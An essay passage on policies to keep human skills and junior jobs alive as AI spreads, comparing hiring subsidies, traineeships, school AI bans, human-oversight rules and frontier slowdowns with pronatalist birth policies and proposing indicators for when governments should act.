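A subsidy for junior posts pays for many hires that would have happened anyway, just as a baby bonus pays for many births that would have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that firms would hire 100,000 beginners in a year without help, and that a government payment of $10,000 for each junior hire raises hiring by 5 per cent. The government then pays $1.05 billion for 105,000 hires, of which only 5,000 are extra, so each extra hire costs $210,000. If firms would have hired 2,000 of those people the following year, only 3,000 hires are extra and each costs $350,000. Either sum would pay a typical beginner's salary for at least two years, so a government that got such a weak response would do better to create training posts itself.

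*Take a chance on me* (Cominetti, Diniz and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Resolution Foundation think tank, estimates what it costs in Britain to put one extra young person in work for a year.

| Measure | Extra young people in work | Cost per extra year of work |
|---|---|---|
| Youth Jobs Grant of £3,000 per hire | 2,800 a year | £37,000 |
| Jobs Guarantee, a six-month wage subsidy | 17,500 a year | £38,000 |
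| Partial cut in employers' payroll tax for under-25s | 7,000 | £137,000 |
| No employers' payroll tax for under-25s | 38,000 | About £134,000 |

The tax cuts cost more than three times as much per job because most of the money goes to firms for young people they would employ anyway. The grant, which opened in June 2026, covers only 18- to 24-year-olds who have been on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for at least six months. But 57 per cent of people who have claimed for six to twelve months find work within a year without any grant, so much of the money still goes to hires that would have happened anyway. The Jobs Guarantee is for people who have claimed for at least 18 months, of whom only 35 per cent would find work without it, but it pays employers far more per person.

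These estimates leave out any lasting effect on a young person's career, which could be the main benefit. Britain's Kickstart scheme paid for six-month jobs for 16- to 24-year-olds during the pandemic. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Kickstart Scheme* (2024) found that, two years after starting, the share of participants in unsubsidised work was 11 percentage points higher than in a similar group who did not take part. The department expects society to gain £3.15 over five years for every pound spent, although the Treasury gets back only 49p. Participants volunteered, so they may have been keener to work than the comparison group.

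The evaluation also cannot show that Kickstart created jobs, because participants may have taken posts that other young people would have filled. Employers had to promise that every post was additional, but the National Audit Office's *Employment support* found in 2021 that the department did not know whether the jobs would have existed without the scheme.

Since October 2025, Singapore has offered 800 traineeships in companies and government agencies to graduates who cannot find permanent jobs. By the end of July 2026, 280 trainees had finished and about half of them had found jobs, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on GRIT* (2026). Four in ten of those with jobs, or about 56 people, were hired by the organisation that trained them. The ministry expects the figures to improve, but it has published no comparison with similar graduates who did not take part.

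The low pay, S$1,800 to S$2,400 a month, reduces deadweight in a way that a baby bonus cannot, because graduates with better options go elsewhere. The bottom of that range is less than half the median graduate's starting salary. In the South China Morning Post's *‘Ashamed’: Singapore graduates settle for half pay in brutal jobs market* (2026), one trainee described taking the job as eating "humble pie". The Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on GRIT outcomes* (2026) reports that many applicants turned down a place because they had found full-time work, and applications have fallen by 85 per cent since the launch. But the low pay may also put off graduates who need the help.

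Governments disagree about how widely to offer such support. Singapore's then manpower minister, Tan See Leng, rejected a national on-the-job training scheme because broad wage subsidies might push out older workers (The Online Citizen, *Tan See Leng rejects national on-the-job training scheme, backs targeted GRIT approach*, 2026). In October 2026 Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, urged governments to give firms incentives to hire new graduates (Tham, *Govts must incentivise private sector to hire fresh grads*, 2026). Hong Kong has since announced a subsidy of up to HK$6,000 a month for 10,000 additional posts for inexperienced young people (Human Resources Online, *Hong Kong unveils 'Graduate Employment Launch' to subsidise employers hiring young talent*).

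A job protects a skill only if beginners practise that skill. *Fixing the ‘bottom rung’* (Koh, 2026) reports that Singapore's employers once hired junior software developers to write routine code, but now expect them to check AI-written drafts for security and logic. Among the programmers Shen and Tamkin studied, learning with AI did the most harm to the ability to find errors. *Year-long internships to be offered to 3,000 tertiary students* (Koh, 2026) reports that Singapore will also offer 3,000 such internships over three years to counter AI's effect on entry-level jobs. A year is long enough to teach an intern to work unaided, but only if the host firm sets aside time for teaching.

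An American bill would give companies a tax credit of 30 per cent, up to $2,500 per employee a year, for teaching staff to use, manage and build AI systems, according to Fox Business' *Bipartisan bill looks to prepare workforce for AI future*. That may help workers keep their jobs, but it would not preserve their ability to work without AI.

If a hiring subsidy only brings hires forward, junior hiring will drop below its earlier trend when the payments stop. If subsidised trainees learn little on the job, they will do no better on an unaided task at the end of their contract than similar people who had no traineeship. A government can check for both problems cheaply if it plans the comparisons before the payments start.

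### Persuading people to keep practising

Ministry campaigns have no measurable record of raising births, so there is little reason to expect posters or speeches to persuade people to write their own letters instead of using AI. The Georgian patriarch probably did raise births, but he was the most trusted man in the country and offered parents something they wanted.

AI literacy lessons are the nearest equivalent so far. High-school students in New York City must complete a 45-minute module twice a year, a total of 90 minutes (Sequeira, 2026, *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use*). The lessons aim to teach students about AI's potential, pitfalls and biases, not to persuade them to do without it.

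A campaign about how to use AI may have better prospects than one against using it. In the trials by Liu and colleagues, the people who did worse afterwards were those who asked for answers rather than hints. Asking for a hint takes the user a few minutes, a much smaller sacrifice than having a child or giving up chatbots. But the participants who used hints chose to do so, and persuading others to copy them might not produce the same result.

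Surveys would be a poor way to judge such a campaign. Pope John Paul II's visit to Brazil changed women's stated intentions far more than it changed births. Students may similarly learn to give the approved answer about responsible AI use but keep pasting their homework into a chatbot. The campaign has worked only if their chat records contain fewer requests for finished answers or their unaided test scores rise.

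### Rules for schools, exams and hospitals

In September 2026 New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest American school districts, restricted pupils' use of generative AI. New York imposed a one-year pause for about 600,000 children up to eighth grade, roughly two-thirds of its pupils, and limited high school use to five pilot programmes and some specialist courses. Los Angeles barred all students from using generative AI on district devices for the school year while a committee works out future rules.

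The phone pouches in American schools suggest that such rules can change what happens during lessons. Chatbots are harder to remove than phones, because companies keep adding AI to software that schools already use. New York said it would drop 38 programs or disable their AI features, but its schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, acknowledged that others might remain (Gould, 2026, *NYC students face AI ban in new school year*). Google now puts an AI summary above its search results by default. Los Angeles told students not to interact with these summaries, but they will find it hard to "unsee" the answer (Klein, 2026, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*).

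Homework is a bigger gap in classroom AI bans. Strict phone rules in English schools did not clearly reduce pupils' total daily phone use. New York treats AI use on an essay as plagiarism, but teachers there say it is widespread and hard to prove. Samuels wants parents to prevent AI use at home. A ban on AI in class will protect writing only if pupils do more of their writing in class.

Both districts have blocked ChatGPT before, Los Angeles in December 2022 and New York in January 2023, according to Tech Policy Press. New York dropped its ban within months. Parents now support restrictions more actively, and the movement is spreading. By September 2026, about half the candidates for Chicago's school board had signed a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium.

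Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) notes that some studies found that AI tutors improve learning, but others linked AI-assisted essays to weaker critical thinking. A blanket ban removes useful tutors along with the tools that write essays. Opponents of New York's rules argue that pupils will also miss the chance to learn about AI from teachers.

New York officials say the pause will give them time to study the effects, but they will learn little from the year without a comparison. They could give a sample of eighth-graders a supervised writing test and compare the results with those of similar pupils in cities that have no ban. Los Angeles could also repeat the comparison of text and graph problems in the ALEKS maths programme. If the ban works, students working unsupervised should spend more time on text problems again, and their supervised scores on those problems should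 recover relative to their scores on graph problems. If neither happens, students have probably moved their AI use to their own devices.

Exams without AI are simpler to enforce because a supervisor can watch the candidates. They also give students a reason to practise, as the ban on AI in elite programming contests may do for contestants. But students may then practise only what the exam covers, and a three-hour exam cannot test whether someone can research and write a long argument.

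For doctors the choice is less clear, because practice without AI can harm patients. In the trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma by 14.4 percentage points. If a hospital required doctors to do one colonoscopy in ten without AI, they would miss adenomas in about 1.4 more patients in every 100 (a tenth of 14.4). If the practice prevented the whole six-point loss of unaided skill found in Poland, and the AI system was unavailable for one examination in 100, the practice would prevent missed adenomas in only 0.06 patients in every 100. That is less than a twentieth of the 1.4 additional patients whose adenomas would be missed.

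This comparison is rough, because the figures come from different patients and the one per cent is invented. It also leaves out the possibility that a practised doctor catches more of what the AI misses while using it. But it suggests that hospitals should not make doctors practise on real patients merely to prepare for a system failure. Airlines make pilots practise in simulators, and a hospital could test its doctors on recorded examinations in which experts have marked the growths. If scores on those recordings fell, managers would have a reason to act before patients were harmed.

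### Requiring a human decision

A government cannot require anyone to have a child, but it can require a firm or public office to use a person for a task. New Jersey has banned self-service petrol since 1949, so attendants still fill drivers' tanks. Such a rule can preserve a job for generations, though perhaps few people would miss the job if it disappeared.

New York City's school rules prohibit teachers from using AI to grade, handle crises or make decisions about students, according to *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026). Kulveit and colleagues propose broader laws that would mandate human oversight of critical decisions, limit AI's autonomy in some fields, and restrict AI systems' ownership of assets and participation in markets.

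Laws that limit AI's role in decisions or require human review may not hold. Firms have a stronger incentive to evade a limit the more money they lose by obeying it, and they may delegate decisions to AI despite the law. AI may also work too fast and on too large a scale for people to review its work without using AI themselves. An official who approves 300 AI recommendations a day can comply with a review requirement without exercising any judgment.

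Romania's abortion ban is an extreme example of people finding ways around a rule that burdened them heavily. Births had almost returned to their old level within two decades. Human-oversight rules are much milder and easier to inspect, but the official statistics could look just as good after people had stopped overseeing decisions. Counting the decisions signed by a person would not detect this.

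An inspector could instead plant errors. Airport security systems already insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to check that staff are paying attention. If an inspector slipped 50 faulty AI recommendations into a benefits office's caseload and officials rejected only five, the human decision would have become a formality. The office would then have to give each official fewer cases and more training, or admit that its decisions are automated and let people appeal on that basis.

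### Acting on the companies that supply AI

Governments can also tax AI companies, tell them how to design their products, or slow the development of new models. The record on births is little help in judging these measures. Smoking is a closer parallel, since steady tax rises were among the measures that reduced it. But many chatbots are free to use, so a tax on AI companies would not necessarily raise the price for a student. People can also download some models and run them without paying anyone.

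Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenues progressively and using some of the money to subsidise human participation in key sectors. Such a tax could fund training posts even if it didn't discourage anyone from using AI. They also warn that relying on the state to share out AI's profits would make people more dependent on the state and the state less dependent on them. Subsidised work avoids part of this problem because people keep contributing, but the subsidy lasts only as long as the government is willing to pay it.

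Design rules seem attractive because a supplier can change a product for millions of users at once. Michael Mulgrew, who leads New York's teachers' union, wants the city to "start at the source" rather than leave teachers to discover which software breaks the policy. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigns against AI in schools, argues that restrictions push companies to remove the worst features. A district that buys software for hundreds of thousands of pupils has some power to demand such changes.

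Trials disagree about whether students learn more from hints or from explained answers, so a design rule that required hints could make some products worse. A safer rule would require companies that sell to schools to test students without the tool several weeks after they use it, and to publish the results. The rule would be failing if companies met it with short trials of products that students hardly use.

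Some 2026 proposals target the most advanced models. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed risk assessments, outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

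Slowing frontier AI development would give schools and employers more time to adapt, but it would not remove the tools people already have. The ordinary chatbot that lowered Turkish students' exam scores is already years old. A three-month wait is also very short compared with the time it takes to train a doctor. A slowdown might do more for employment, because firms will replace more beginners as models improve. Proposals for a slowdown mainly address safety and control, so governments should not count them as skills policy.

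A country that limits AI on its own gives up some of AI's economic benefits. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the countries whose people have the least influence could end up with the strongest economies, and they think success depends on international coordination. School rules, such as requiring children to write their own essays, avoid most of this problem because they don't reduce a country's exports.

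### The case for adapting

Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's Pensions Commission from 2003 to 2006, thinks most countries should not try to reverse low fertility. Turner (2025) argues in *The Case for Gradual Population Decline* that 1.5 to 2 children per woman is probably better for human welfare than anything above replacement level. A smaller population means cheaper housing, less pressure on nature and somewhat higher wages for low-paid workers. Raising the retirement age in line with life expectancy would remove about half of the apparent rise in Britain's ratio of pensioners to workers.

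Turner's main argument is about productivity. People in rich countries now spend at least 60 per cent less of their adult lives working than people did in 1800, yet output per head is 15 times higher. It takes fewer than 3 per cent of working-age adults in those countries to grow enough food for everyone. Turner expects AI and robots to continue this trend, and calls it absurd to worry about a shortage of jobs and a shortage of workers at the same time.

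Turner accepts that East Asia's exceptionally low fertility will cause serious problems if it lasts. Several European countries have also fallen below 1.5, the bottom of Turner's preferred range, so Turner's argument now applies to fewer countries. But it is still a good reason for a country with 1.7 children per woman not to spend several per cent of GDP on a target it will probably miss.

One could also argue that some skills don't need protection. Few people in rich countries can milk a cow, use a slide rule or take shorthand, and hardly anyone thinks they are worse off for it. Machines took over the work reliably, and people used the time for something else. A government that had protected shorthand in 1980 would have wasted money and its trainees' time. By the same reasoning, if AI writes routine code well, losing that skill may harm only the programmers who enjoyed using it.

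Losing shorthand is different from losing the ability to write an argument, which people use to find out what they think and to judge what others tell them. Kulveit and colleagues would also object that growth can hide a loss of influence. People might get richer each year, through dividends or state payments, while making fewer of the decisions that shape their lives. Adapting works well for a skill that was only a means to a product, but it works badly for participation, because a substitute can't take part in public life for someone the way a machine can grow their food.

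Adapting to low births can also speed up the social change caused by AI. Singapore has long promoted automation because low births and limits on foreign labour slow the growth of its workforce. In June 2026 its economic review called on the country to adapt faster to a world driven by AI (Tan, 2026, *Economic review wraps up with call for Singapore to adapt faster*). The same government is now paying for traineeships because firms are hiring fewer graduates. These policies are partly compatible, since robots can replace missing construction workers while graduates train in offices. But a state that spends heavily on replacing labour across the whole economy should expect to spend more on keeping beginners in work.

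A middle course is to let most people drop a skill while a small group keeps it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars, then brought the lessons back in 2015 because an enemy could jam or hack satellite navigation. Restarting them was fairly easy because the Academy still had the books and some instructors. In a profession of 3,000 people who each work for 30 years, teaching the skill to 10 of the 100 newcomers each year would keep the number who have it at 300. If the whole profession needed it again, each of those 300 would have to teach nine colleagues.

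### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Engle and colleagues think birth rates are harder to raise than to lower because people hate to give up a standard of living they are used to. If people are as reluctant to give up the time AI saves them, keeping a child writing unaided will be easier than persuading an adult to start again after ten years of using a chatbot. Nobody has tested this for AI, but the possibility is a reason to act early, since a government that waits for proof may face the harder task.

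The case for waiting is that the evidence of harm is weak. In testimony to the US Senate in 2026, the economist Liya Palagashvili said the evidence does not yet show that AI is the main cause of young workers' trouble finding a first job. A government that acted on it might spend billions protecting jobs from AI when high interest rates were the reason there were fewer jobs.

How long a government can safely wait depends on how quickly the number of people with the skill falls. In the profession of 3,000, if no newcomer learned the skill for five years, 2,500 people would still have it, and one in five of them could restore it by each teaching a colleague. Waiting a few years for better evidence would therefore do little harm, provided that the veterans keep practising. Waiting is riskier with children because a school teaches each age group to write only once. A pupil who starts secondary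 school in 2026 will have left before a ten-year study is finished.

It therefore makes sense to act now on basic skills in schools, using rules that are cheap and easy to withdraw, and to wait longer before subsidising a whole profession. New York's one-year pause fits this approach because it will lapse unless officials renew it. Singapore's acting manpower minister, Jasmin Lau, describes her ministry's plans for more worker support as "anticipatory". She intends to adjust existing schemes instead of creating new ones, according to Ng (2026) in *MOM plans to increase worker support ahead of job market shifts*. A government can expand or shrink an existing scheme faster than it can build a new one in a crisis.

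### What to measure and when to act

Unemployment and output statistics will miss most of the problem. Some better measures already exist, and others would be cheap to create. The thresholds in this table are suggestions, not research findings, and each country would have to adjust them.

| Measure | When to act | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly supervised tests, without AI, of a sample of pupils and adults | Scores fall two years running while AI-assisted work improves | More writing and exams under supervision |
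| Newcomers who learn a critical skill for each skilled person who retires | Below 1 for three years | Training posts for at least a small group |
| Junior hiring at firms that use AI, compared with similar firms that do not | A gap that lasts two years and does not follow interest rates | Subsidies for the people least likely to find work |
| Planted errors that human reviewers catch | Clearly fewer than a skilled person working alone would catch | Fewer cases per reviewer |

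The second measure works like replacement level for births. When the ratio falls below 1, the number of people with the skill will eventually shrink, even if the average member of the profession is as skilled as before. Medical colleges and engineering institutes could calculate the ratio from their membership records and a short unaided test for newcomers.

The third needs better data than most countries have. According to Senator Banks's office (2026), one witness at a July 2026 Senate hearing recommended linking businesses' answers about AI use to their hiring and wages, and adding occupations to the wage records that employers already file. Either change would let researchers see which jobs shrink at firms that adopt AI, instead of inferring this from national totals.

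Singapore shows why national totals are hard to interpret. Professionals, managers and technicians now make up nine in ten of the workers its firms lay off, up from six or seven in ten a decade ago. Only 54.9 per cent of laid-off workers find a new job within six months, down from 64.6 per cent. Lau attributes most of the restructuring to tariffs and the conflict in the Middle East, although both changes look like effects of AI on office work. Lau says AI has slowed some hiring but has not yet displaced workers.

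Participation in public life is harder to measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also track the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, how much popular culture people still create, and how hard laws are for a person to understand. A rising share of AI decisions would be a warning sign if people also lost the ability to challenge or overturn them. The rise alone would not call for action, because many of those decisions may be better.

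Each protective measure should also have a condition for ending it. If pupils in New York write no better after three years than similar pupils elsewhere, the city should drop the restrictions. If a hospital has not needed an unaided skill for years, and its AI catches nearly everything an expert would, it can let most of its doctors stop practising that skill. Governments have rarely set such conditions for family benefits, partly because the benefits also reduce child poverty, but a rule that makes people do by hand what a machine does better has no such second purpose.
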